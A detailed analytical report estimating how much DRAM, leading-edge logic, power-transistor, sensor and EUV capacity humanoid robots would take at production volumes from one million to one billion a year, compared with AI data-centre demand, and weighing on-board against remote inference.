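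Sales figures allow a rough check. DRAM makers had revenue of $95 billion in the second half of 2025, according to TrendForce's data in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). If a third of this came from HBM and all ordinary DRAM sold at Samsung's average price for the year, the makers sold 22 exabytes of ordinary DRAM in those six months, or 44 a year. S&P Global gives that price as $0.36, presumably per gigabit. The real figure must be somewhat lower, because prices in the second half were above the year's average. About 40 exabytes a year is a reasonable working figure, enough for roughly 300 million T5000 modules.

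A robot's memory also takes more wafer area than its processor. If a DRAM wafer yields about 1,000 working 16-gigabit dies (an illustrative figure), the 64 dies in a T5000 take 6.4% of a wafer, compared with 1% for the processor. On the same assumption, the world's DRAM lines process about 1.9 million wafers a month. Terafab's full-scale goal of 700,000 memory wafers a month would increase that by more than a third.

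Prices reflect how tight supply has become. The table shows the industry's revenue and TrendForce's figures for contract prices, which makers agree with large customers each quarter. The first two price figures come from Evertiq, the next two from IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), and the last combines that article's forecast with the lower one in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Revenue for the first two quarters of 2026 is calculated from Samsung's sales, its market share and the published growth rate.

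| Quarter | Rise in DRAM contract prices | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | $54 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% (forecast) | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | about 80% | $155 billion |
| Q3 2026 | about 40% | $193 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–20% (forecast) | not yet known |

The price rises in the first three quarters of 2026 compound to an almost fivefold increase. Revenue grew only 3.6-fold over the same period, so unless output fell, the average buyer paid less than five times as much. HBM prices change less, and long-term contracts with price caps now cover nearly half of all purchases. A robot maker without such a contract is more exposed to price rises. Patel estimates that a gigabyte of ordinary memory cost $3 to $4 before the shortage and about $12 by early 2026. At $12, the 128 GB in a T5000 would cost $1,536, half of the module's launch price.

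Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Patel expects no significant new ones before late 2027 or 2028, and TechInsights expects the shortage to last until late in the decade. Until then, most growth has to come from getting more bits from each wafer. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's newest DRAM process, 1c, gives about 70% more bits per wafer than 1a, the process two generations earlier. Makers can raise output this way without building new fabs, but each converted line needs new equipment and time to reach a good yield.

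Little of the new DRAM output reaches phones or robots. Smartphone makers are building fewer phones, but memory makers have moved the freed LPDDR capacity to servers. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026) cites TrendForce's finding that phone makers' allocations are still tight in the fourth quarter. So world DRAM output can grow while the amount available for robots stays flat or shrinks.

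The flash memory in a robot's storage drive comes from separate fabs, where AI demand is also growing fast. TrendForce expects data centres to buy over 80% more flash storage, measured in bits, in 2026 than in 2025. It forecasts that flash contract prices will rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter and notes that customers have already reserved most of the added supply for data centres. But phone and PC makers are buying less flash, and some PC brands have reduced the storage in their main models. A robot maker can do the same, since a smaller drive limits how much a robot can record but does not slow its AI model.

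### Advanced packaging

Judging by its memory and die size, Jetson Thor very probably doesn't use CoWoS. It has no HBM, and its LPDDR5X memory reaches only about a tenth of the speed of one HBM4 stack, which ordinary circuit-board wiring can handle. Its 400 mm² die doesn't need to be split into several pieces, because a lithography machine can print it in one exposure. A future robot processor made of several dies could need advanced packaging.

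AI accelerators depend on CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Each accelerator is also likely to need more of that capacity as packages grow. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and 周 reports plans for packages 14 times that area, with up to 20 HBM stacks, in 2028.

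TSMC said in October that demand for CoWoS packaging was still strong and that it would provide enough capacity. That promise is more credible than one about N3 would be, because packaging is much simpler than making chips and its lines take less time to build. Patel describes CoWoS as a past bottleneck that the industry has largely overcome. If robots carry their own processors, they don't add to demand for CoWoS.

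### Power electronics

AI servers need the same kind of power transistors as robot joints. The servers use them to lower the supply voltage to the roughly one volt that a processor needs. The most common type is a silicon transistor called a MOSFET, and there is good evidence that AI is taking up capacity to make them.

The clearest case is PSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. From February 2026 it could no longer fill all its customers' orders on its 200 mm wafer lines, according to 洪 in *英飛凌宣布調漲部分功率IC產品 力積電也喊漲*. AI servers and other AI devices needed more MOSFETs, although a large customer had reduced its orders for another kind of power transistor. PSMC was also considering clearing part of a 200 mm clean room for advanced packaging machines. Demand for advanced packaging could therefore leave robot makers with fewer power chips, even if their processors never use CoWoS.

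Infineon announced higher prices from April, partly because of AI data centres. *Infineon sees AI demand outpacing supply as customers lock in long-term capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that its largest data-centre customers have since reserved capacity for several years. Manufacturers cited in *Power component prices keep rising as supply tightens* (Liu, 2026) say that profitable AI products are crowding out others. Across the industry, prices in the first half of 2026 were 15–20% higher than a year earlier, and Taiwanese makers planned a further 10–15% rise from October for customers without contracts, according to UDN's *功率半導體漲價又一波 電力革命引爆缺貨潮*. DRAM prices have risen much more. Suppliers cited in *AI drives power semiconductors into at least a two-year shortage* (Liu, 2026) said that supply would stay tight for years, though they benefit if customers believe this.

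AI demand is only one reason prices are rising. Materials have become more expensive, and Chinese makers report strong orders from electric cars as well as AI servers, according to DIGITIMES's *China power semiconductor makers raise prices as AI and vehicle demand grows* (2026). A robot maker that needs MOSFETs competes with both industries for them.

A planned change in data centres will shift the conflict. Racks of accelerators now draw so much power that their designers want to supply them with direct current at 800 V. The current I needed for a power P at a voltage V is

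I = P/V

so a rack that uses 120 kW draws 2,500 amperes at 48 V but only 150 at 800 V. Lower current means thinner cables and much less wasted heat. But the transistors that first handle the 800 V have to withstand far more than those in a robot with a 48 V battery. Silicon carbide suits such voltages, and a 48 V motor drive has no reason to use it. New silicon carbide lines for data centres therefore take little from robots.

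Robots and AI servers use similar power transistors at lower voltages. After the first conversion, a server still has to step the power down to one volt, and the silicon and gallium nitride transistors that do this resemble those in a robot's joints. An 800 V system doesn't reduce the number of these later stages much. Its timing is also uncertain. Infineon's Peter Wawer says in UDN's *趨勢觀察／功率半導體 決勝AI供電新戰場* that the industry has settled on 800 V as a direction but has not finished the safety standards.

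Manufacturers can expand these lines more easily than leading-edge ones because only the leading-edge lines need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Infineon is spending extra to bring fab capacity into use sooner. Export controls still let Chinese chipmakers buy equipment for mature nodes, and they continue to invest in them. A motor drive can also use transistors from many suppliers, though switching usually requires some redesign of its circuit board.

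### Sensors and microcontrollers

AI data centres use little of the output of sensor production lines. A server measures its own temperature, current and fan speed, but it has no image sensors, motion sensors or joint encoders. Phone makers are the biggest buyers of image sensors, and their business is shrinking because memory has become so expensive. Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026. Since every phone has several cameras, the AI boom may free image-sensor capacity for robots. The force sensors in robots' wrists and ankles remain scarce, however, because they are slow to calibrate.

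Microcontrollers are a partial exception. Servers contain a few to manage fans and power supplies, and some fabs that make microcontrollers also make power-management chips for AI servers. The quantities are small, but if a fab uses more of its wafers for the power-management chips, robot makers could wait longer for ordinary joint controllers.

### Lithography machines

Leading-edge logic and advanced DRAM come from different fabs, but both need EUV machines. More logic capacity therefore means fewer machines for memory makers, and vice versa. In the third quarter of 2026, 54% of ASML's equipment revenue came from logic makers and 46% from memory makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The same article gives the output of ASML's standard EUV machines, leaving out a newer type that chipmakers are only starting to adopt:

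| Year | Standard EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 planned |
| 2027 | about 85 planned |
| 2028 | about 110 if ASML carries out a second expansion |

ASML expects these numbers to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 and is looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure. Its suppliers limit how fast it can grow. Zeiss makes the mirrors in small numbers and to extreme precision, and Patel argues that neither company can train enough specialists quickly. He expected ASML to make only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, so its current plan is about two years ahead of his estimate.

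Patel also works out how many machines AI needs. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators require 1.1 million passes. The DRAM and the 5 nm wafers bring the total to about 2 million. If a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

One gigawatt a year therefore occupies about three and a half machines.

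The rate of 75 wafers an hour is the least certain number in this calculation. Tom's Hardware reports that the current machine is rated at 230 wafers an hour. At that speed, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines. Real production is slower than the rated speed because many layers need a longer exposure, but the threefold gap still leaves the estimate with a wide margin of error.

The same method works for a robot with a T5000. Its processor takes about 1% of a wafer that goes through at most 20 EUV passes, which comes to at most about 0.2 passes per robot. Its memory takes 6.4% of a DRAM wafer, and Patel's totals imply about five passes per wafer, which adds about 0.3. At roughly half a pass per robot, one EUV machine could print the critical layers for more than a million robots a year, even at Patel's slow rate. One gigawatt of accelerators uses as much EUV time as nearly four million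 robots. This comparison depends on the assumed die sizes and yields, but not on the machine's speed.

According to Patel, a shortage of clean rooms is the main limit on chipmakers in 2026 and 2027, and he expects EUV machines to become the main limit around 2028. He counted 250 to 300 EUV machines in the world's fabs in early 2026. If ASML carries out its plan and then makes 110 a year in 2029 and 2030, the total will reach roughly 730 to 780 by the end of the decade. Chipmakers can also upgrade old machines, and a model due in early 2027 will be about 13% faster.

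### The lines in order of conflict

For robots that run their AI models on board, DRAM ranks above leading-edge logic because a robot's memory takes more wafers than its processor does, AI servers buy the same LPDDR5X, and three companies make most of the world's supply.

| Line | What a robot takes | What AI takes | Late 2026 | Growth | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Up to 128 GB, about 6% of a wafer | HBM, server memory and LPDDR5X | Demand exceeds supply; prices still rising | More bits per wafer now; new fabs from late 2027 or 2028 | High |
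| Leading-edge logic | One die, about 1% of a wafer | Just under 60% of N3 wafers; 86% forecast for 2027 | N3 beyond full use | Mostly from 2028 | High at TSMC, lower at Samsung |
| Power electronics | About 200 to 450 transistors | Silicon, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips | Tight; moderate price rises | No EUV machines needed | Moderate |
| Flash | About 1 TB | Data-centre drives | Tight for data centres, weaker demand elsewhere | Customers have reserved most new output | Moderate to low |
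| Microcontrollers | About 40 to 75 | A few per server | Some pressure from power-management chips | No EUV machines needed | Low |
| Advanced packaging | Probably none | Over 90% of CoWoS in 2025 | Strong demand | Faster than new fabs | Very low |
| Sensors | Four image sensors, a motion sensor and the joint encoders | Almost none | Phone makers need fewer image sensors | Depends on the type of sensor | Almost none |

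## How many robots could be built and how many chips they would take

A humanoid with a Jetson Thor takes about 1% of a leading-edge logic wafer and about 6% of a DRAM wafer. Whether those amounts strain the fabs depends much more on how many robots companies build in a year than on how many are already at work, because a robot needs its chips only once, apart from repairs. Estimates of yearly output around 2030 run from about half a million humanoids to ten million, and Elon Musk has spoken of billions in the longer term. The calculations below therefore use 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion robots a year.

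### What factories and gearboxes allow

In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed nearly unlimited demand, plenty of money, and human engineers and workers in charge of the expansion. In their main example, demand jumps at the end of 2027, and they estimate the annual production rate the world could reach by the end of 2030.

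One of their estimates comes from history. American fighter-plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War brought a rush of orders, and by 2.8 a year afterwards. When Ukraine needed artillery shells, growth in American and European production went from almost nothing to a factor of 1.7 a year. In the most comparable cases, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid output to reach roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, with a doubling time of about nine months, which is a growth factor of 2.5 a year. Three years of faster growth would then give

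200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million

Denain and Rivière give the range as 10–30 million a year. Wartime comparisons could mislead in either direction. A government at war can order car makers to build tanks, which no robot company can do. But a machine that replaces manual labour could be worth far more than any product on the list, so companies might invest more to build it.

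Counting the factories and parts gives lower numbers. For factory space, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility wants to build 10,000 humanoids a year. They assumed it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At this density, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 km²), as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so even 60% of its target is 12 to 40 times its present output. The estimate is believable mainly because car factories reach a similar density, 0.1 cars per square foot.

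Precision gearboxes set a tighter limit than floor space. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes of the right kind a year, which robots use in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and about 2 million cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The fairly simple humanoid in Epoch AI's parts list needs six planetary and four cycloidal gearboxes:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000

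Current gearbox output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025, but only if no other machines used those gearboxes. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and supplies of servo motors for about 4.5 million.

Robots with dexterous hands could need three or more times as many gearboxes, which would lower the limit. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would hold back the first wave of robots, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such hands. They point out that Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, has done precise work with simple grippers.

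Gearbox makers can also expand. Judging by their current plans, they will produce at least twice today's output by 2028 and four times by 2030. If demand jumped, they might increase output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. In Epoch AI's example, companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of production at full speed. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They consider 5–10 million plausible if gearbox makers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simpler hands. These ranges deserve more weight than the 10–30 million estimated from history because they are based on the particular parts humanoids need.

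Other robots would add to the demand for chips. For the same date, Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8–15 million a year, more than for humanoids, and they consider 100–200 million drones achievable. Most drones need little memory, but that many could still use a lot in total. If each had 4 GB (an illustrative figure), 200 million drones would use about as much DRAM as 8 million humanoids with 96 GB each.

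### What forecasters and Musk expect

Bank forecasts for 2030 are lower than Epoch AI's ranges, partly because the banks don't assume a sudden jump in demand. Goldman Sachs expects companies to ship 75,000 humanoids in 2026, 890,000 in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035, according to El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones*. It expects the average price to fall from about $42,000 in 2025 to $21,000 in 2035. For China, Morgan Stanley forecasts 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and up to 446,000 a year by 2030, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030*. The Morgan Stanley forecast includes only robots sold to customers, not prototypes or robots that makers use in their own factories.

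| Estimate | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 | 446,000 | – |
| IDC, world | – | about 750,000 | – |
| Goldman Sachs, world | 75,000 | 890,000 | 6.5 million |
| Epoch AI, world, after a jump in demand | – | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible | – |

The banks have raised their forecasts quickly. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected China to ship only 14,000 humanoids that year. *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) reports that the bank later doubled the forecast to 28,000 and in June raised it to 50,000, because Chinese makers were increasing production faster than expected. Goldman Sachs has raised its 2030 forecast about 3.5-fold from 256,000, and its 2035 forecast about 4.6-fold from 1.4 million. Forecasts that change this much within a year or so are reliable only to an order of magnitude, which for 2030 is about a million.

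Some of the best-known forecasts give the number of robots in use instead of yearly output. In April 2025 Morgan Stanley expected 13 million humanoids in use by 2035, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). Goldman Sachs's newer figures imply that companies will have sold about 19 million by the end of 2035, if sales grow at a steady rate between the years it gives. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts more than a billion in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. If a robot lasts ten years (an illustrative figure), keeping a billion in use would take 100 million replacements a year.

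Tesla wants its Fremont line to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week, or 1.04 million a year. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target date, though Elon Musk has allowed for a later one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'* mentions a report, which Tesla has not confirmed, that the company has ordered parts for roughly 5,000 robots. Musk's long-term target for the larger Optimus factory under construction in Texas is 10 million robots a year, according to Teslarati. Halk TV's *Musk robot ordusu hazırlıyor* reports that he has also suggested 50 to 100 million a year for a later model, Optimus 5.

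In March 2026 Musk said that Tesla might eventually build as many as 10 billion robots a year, or 10 to 100 times its output of cars, according to CBS News' *What is Elon Musk's Terafab chip project?*. That is more than one new robot a year for every person alive. For 10 billion robots to be even 100 times its car output, Tesla would have to build 100 million cars a year, more than all the world's car makers build now.

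A million robots a year is close to the forecasts for 2030 and to the capacity of the Fremont line. Ten million is the top of the range Epoch AI considers plausible. A hundred million would be consistent with a world that has a billion humanoids. Musk has suggested a billion a year only in his most extreme statements.

### Wafers for the robot processors

The number of wafers W that a year's robots need for one kind of chip is

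W = R × c ÷ g

where R is the number of robots, c the number of these chips in each robot and g the number of good dies on a wafer. The estimate by Chiam and colleagues of ten thousand wafers per million robot processors implies 100 good dies of 400 mm² per wafer.

The geometry supports this figure. A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 whole dies of 400 mm², so the figure requires 70% of them to work. In the background section's yield model, that corresponds to 0.09 defects per square centimetre, slightly below the 0.1 assumed there. At half the assumed density (0.05), a million processors would take about 8,500 wafers, and at twice the density (0.2), about 15,500. Die size matters more. At 780 mm², the larger estimate for Thor's die, a million robots would need about 33,000 wafers.

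At 100 good dies per wafer and one processor per robot, building 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion robots a year would take 10,000, 100,000, 1 million or 10 million wafers, respectively. The 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic that Patel counts for one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators could supply processors for 5.5 million robots. Ten million robots a year would therefore take as many leading-edge wafers as 1.8 gigawatts of accelerators, and 100 million would take as many as 18 gigawatts.

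TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each node, so estimating the share of world supply that robots would take requires an assumption. If, for illustration, its 3 nm and 5 nm families together produce 300,000 wafers a month, or 3.6 million a year, the processors for a million robots would take 0.3% of that output. Ten million robots would take 2.8%, 100 million would take 28%, and a billion would need almost three times the whole output. Adding a second processor to each robot, for backup or more speed, would double these shares.

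### Memory per robot

Tesla's changing plans for its AI5 processor show how uncertain a robot's memory needs are. In early October 2026 Musk announced that the chip's LPDDR5 memory would be cut from 144 to 72 GB, and the memory of its successor, AI6, from 216 to 144 GB, to secure enough for mass production of Optimus. IT之家's *马斯克：为推进 Optimus 机器人量产，特斯拉 AI5 芯片内存用量砍半* reports his argument that memory speed limits performance more than size does. He expected the effect on Optimus to be negligible because the speed stays the same. Nvidia makes a similar case for its T3000 module.

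Musk soon raised the figure to 96 GB, because Tesla would otherwise have been the only company to use the smallest version of this memory, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tesla AI5, Musk cambia ancora idea*. Articles from later in October still use 72 GB, but the calculations here use 96 GB, Musk's most recent figure. Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* reports that he said in November that AI5 would go into Optimus while Tesla's cars stayed on the older AI4. Tesla's cars and robots therefore won't compete for this chip.

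The 96 GB then have to be compared with world output. The yardstick here is the 45 exabytes or so of ordinary DRAM that the world's lines could make in a year if none of them made HBM. TrendForce relays a lower figure for world capacity, 40 exabytes, from the newspaper Commercial Times. The number of wafers favours 45. Wccftech reports a forecast that DRAM makers will have capacity for 1.955 million wafers a month in 2026. At the 1,000 good dies per wafer assumed earlier, that is

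1,955,000 × 12 × 1,000 × 2 GB ≈ 47 exabytes a year

With 40 exabytes instead of 45, every share in the following table would be an eighth higher.

| Memory per robot | 1 million robots a year | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% | 89% |
| 96 GB (one AI5) | 0.2% | 2.1% | 21% | 213% |
| 192 GB (two AI5s) | 0.4% | 4.3% | 43% | 427% |
| 200 GB | 0.4% | 4.4% | 44% | 444% |

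The lowest case, 40 GB, is close to a forecast by the market research firm Counterpoint, which expects the average humanoid's memory to grow from 19 GB in 2026 to 39 GB in 2030, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Today's robot models would fit in 40 GB. Chiam and colleagues put most of the leading ones at 5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and at one byte per parameter the largest of these would take 14 GB. Goldman Sachs's estimate of chip costs also suggests a modest amount of memory. It includes $600–800 or more per robot for memory and storage, according to 龙, in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. At the $12 a gigabyte that Patel gave for early 2026, that would buy 50 to 67 GB of DRAM if none of it were spent on flash.

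The highest case, 200 GB, comes from a forecast about cars. In September 2026 Sanjay Mehrotra, the chief executive of the memory maker Micron, said that cars that can drive without human supervision in at least some areas typically contain more than 200 GB of DRAM and several terabytes of flash. He expected similar growth to reach humanoids later but gave no figure for them. IT之家 nevertheless reports 200 GB as Micron's figure for each humanoid, and a user on X multiplied it by 10 billion robots to get 2 trillion GB, about 44 years of world DRAM output. Musk announced the cut to AI5's memory in reply to that post. 200 GB could still be a reasonable upper case, because each generation of Nvidia's Jetson has doubled the memory, from 32 GB in Xavier to 64 GB in Orin and 128 GB in Thor, and Chiam and colleagues expect the increase to continue.

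Counterpoint has also forecast total demand. It expects all humanoids sold in 2026 to need 8,300 terabits of DRAM and those sold in 2030 to need 172,000. Eight bits make a byte, so the 2030 figure is

172,000 terabits ÷ 8 = 21,500 terabytes = 0.0215 exabytes

or about 0.05% of 45 exabytes. Dividing it by 39 GB per robot gives about 550,000 humanoids in 2030, a little below IDC's forecast. Infobae's *La advertencia de Elon Musk* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figures in terabytes, which makes them eight times too large, but even then they would amount to only 0.4% of world output.

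According to Infobae, Musk called Counterpoint's estimate absurd and claimed that robots would need more memory than everything else on Earth combined. That would require robots to use more than half of all DRAM. At 96 GB per robot and 2026 DRAM output, this means about 234 million robots a year, over 400 times as many as Counterpoint expects in 2030. Musk's and Counterpoint's figures for memory per robot differ by a factor of only about 2.5, so nearly all of their disagreement is about how many robots there will be and when. Musk gave no date, but if the forecasts for 2030 are right, his claim will not come true by then.

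Shay Boloor, an analyst at Futurum Equities, calculated a case between these extremes. Ten million Optimus robots a year with 72 GB each would need 720 petabytes of memory, or 1.6% of world output. That would be a sizeable business for memory makers but would not strain their fabs much.

At 48 DRAM dies per robot, building 100 million robots a year would take about 400,000 DRAM wafers a month. Wccftech cites an estimate by the bank UBS that a single AI accelerator product planned by OpenAI could require 500,000 to 600,000 DRAM wafers a month between 2026 and 2029. If UBS is right, that product would take as much DRAM capacity as building 125 to 150 million robots a year.

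### Cameras, motion sensors and power transistors

Denain and Rivière put the world's camera production at about 7 billion a year. Nvidia's reference humanoid needs four image sensors, so a million such robots a year would take about 0.06% of that production, and 100 million would take about 6%. A billion a year would take 57%, and manufacturers would have to build new lines. A billion robots with one motion sensor each would take only about 3% of the roughly 31 billion micromechanical sensors made each year. That total includes microphones and pressure sensors, so the share of suitable motion sensors would be higher.

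Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could run short at much lower robot numbers. Maliarenko cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that worldwide demand in 2025 was 2.3 million units. A million humanoids with one lidar each would need 43% of that number. The bank expects demand to grow 300-fold by 2050. Robot makers can also do without lidar by measuring depth with two cameras.

For power transistors, a public count of world production is hard to find, so an estimate has to start from the silicon. The reference humanoid's 31 body joints contain 186 power transistors. If each is a 10 mm² die on a 200 mm wafer (both illustrative figures), a wafer yields about 3,000 of them:

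1,000,000 × 186 ÷ 3,000 = 62,000 wafers a year

The power transistors for a million robots would take about 5,200 wafers a month. Ten million robots would occupy one large fab that processes roughly 50,000 wafers a month, 100 million would occupy ten such fabs, and a billion would occupy a hundred. Separate transistors in the fingers would add to this, but they carry less current and can be much smaller. On these assumptions, a robot's power transistors use 1,860 mm² of silicon, compared with 400 mm² for its processor, though they are made on much cheaper production lines.

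### When each line becomes tight

The table combines these estimates for robots that each have one 400 mm² processor, 96 GB of DRAM, four cameras and one motion sensor. All shares are of output or capacity in about 2026.

| Robots a year | Processor wafers a year | Share of leading-edge logic | DRAM | Share of DRAM | Share of cameras | Share of micromechanical sensors | Power transistors in body joints |
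|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.1 exabytes | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.003% | 186 million |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 2.8% | 1 exabyte | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 1.9 billion |
| 100 million | 1 million | 28% | 9.6 exabytes | 21% | 6% | 0.3% | 19 billion |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 278% | 96 exabytes | 213% | 57% | 3% | 186 billion |

A reasonable test of whether robots would make a component's supply tight is whether they would take 10% of its present output. World DRAM capacity normally grows by 10–15% a year, according to the Commercial Times article, so robots taking that share would absorb most of a year's growth. Robots would reach 10% of leading-edge logic output at about 36 million robots a year. This fits Chiam and colleagues' view that wafer supply tightens only once robots need tens of millions of chips a year, which they expect well after 2030. For DRAM, the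 threshold is about 47 million robots a year at 96 GB each, 22 million at 200 GB, and 112 million at 40 GB. It is 175 million for cameras and about 3 billion for micromechanical sensors. Power transistors would probably become tight at tens of millions of robots a year, when robots would need several large fabs of their own.

By the same test, the supply of precision gearboxes becomes tight at 50,000 humanoids a year, roughly the number companies are building in 2026. If demand jumped, mechanical parts would limit production long before the world's supply of chips did. Gearbox supply currently limits production to 500,000 robots a year, and the processors and memory for that many robots would each take less than 0.2% of world output.

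A robot maker may be unable to get the chips it needs, even if they are a small share of total output. Evertiq reports that DRAM suppliers' inventories are at historic lows, so extra memory for robots has to come from another customer's allocation or from new production. Tesla halved AI5's planned memory when it had barely begun to build Optimus. Prices and supply contracts can therefore affect a robot's design when a company is building only a few thousand units, long before robots use enough memory to cause a shortage.

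By the time companies build tens of millions of robots, chip supply will also have grown. If DRAM output rises by 10–15% a year from 45 exabytes in 2026, it will reach 66 to 79 exabytes in 2030. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* forecasts 24% growth for 2027, and if that rate lasted until 2030, output would reach 106 exabytes. Ten million robots would then take 0.9% to 1.5% of the world's DRAM instead of 2.1%. But TrendForce also expects HBM to take a growing share of DRAM wafers in 2027, so the supply of LPDDR may grow more slowly than the total.

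Even so, robot output grows faster than memory output in every forecast, and when robots reach 10% of world DRAM depends on how long that lasts. Suppose DRAM output grows by 15% a year and each robot has 96 GB. If companies build 10 million humanoids in 2030 and double their output every year after that, robots will reach 10% around 2034, when companies build about 140 million a year. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies growth of 49% a year between 2030 and 2035. If that pace continued, robots would not reach 10% until the late 2040s, when companies would be building nearly a billion a year. Both cases extend growth rates far beyond the evidence. They mainly show that the threshold rises from 47 million robots a year to well over 100 million if DRAM makers have time to expand.

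If Terafab reached its full-scale goal, its 700,000 memory wafers a month could alone supply about 175 million robots a year with 96 GB each, and its 300,000 logic wafers a month could make processors for 360 million. A plant that made only robot chips would need about 4.8 memory wafers for each logic wafer, but Terafab's planned ratio is 2.3. That is closer to the 2.8 in Patel's estimate for Rubin accelerators, which suggests that Tesla and SpaceX plan to use much of the logic output for large AI chips.

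A slump in AI spending could free memory for robots sooner than any new fab could add it. SemiAnalysis reports that DRAM fabs run at about 95% of capacity in a boom and have fallen to as little as 50% in deep downturns. If output fell that far from 45 exabytes a year, the idle capacity could produce more than 20 exabytes a year, enough for over 200 million robots with 96 GB each.

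## Running a robot's model on board or in a data centre

The estimates so far assume that every robot carries its own processor and memory. A robot can also send its camera images to an accelerator in a data centre, or in a server room on the same site, and receive its next movements over the network. One accelerator can then serve several robots. If it takes a share w of a wafer and serves N robots, each robot takes

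w ÷ N

of a wafer, compared with about 1% for a robot with a Jetson Thor. Because w is several times larger for an accelerator than for a Thor, sharing saves silicon only if N is large enough. Sharing also moves the demand to other production lines, since accelerators such as the B300 need HBM and CoWoS packaging.

Robot companies disagree about whether it is better to run a model on the robot or in a data centre. According to Chiam and colleagues, the American humanoid maker Figure runs its model, Helix, entirely on the robot. Physical Intelligence runs its 5-billion-parameter model, π0.7, on an H100 accelerator outside the robot. Nvidia's DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and needs two GB200 accelerators to run in real time. A robot could not carry such chips, because a single Blackwell accelerator draws 1.2–1.4 kW and needs liquid cooling. A whole humanoid draws a few hundred watts in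 normal motion, and its battery stores only about 2 kWh.

### Slow planning and fast control

Many robot models have two layers. A few times a second, a large planning model interprets the scene and selects an action. A small control model turns that plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. To clear a table, for example, the planning model might select a cup and a place to grip it. The control model then corrects the arm's path and keeps the robot upright as the weight shifts.

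Only the planning model can tolerate network delay. If it produces a new plan every 200 ms, a network round trip of 10 ms makes little difference, because the control model continues with the previous plan until the next one arrives. But a control loop that runs 500 times a second has 2 ms for each cycle, so the same round trip would last five cycles. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect many companies to move planning to a data centre and keep control on the robot.

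This division works only if the planning model's output is small. Most current robot models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) considered running the large first part of a VLA called π0 on a server and the small last part on the robot. They calculated that sending the server's intermediate results to the robot would take about 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G, and that a Thor could run the whole model in 53 ms. Splitting the model was slower than running all of it on the robot in most cases, and always slower than running all of it on the server.

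Most VLAs reduce the number of network trips by producing movements in chunks. The robot performs one chunk while the server calculates the next. But each chunk is based on an old image. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that the scene may have changed by the time the robot moves.

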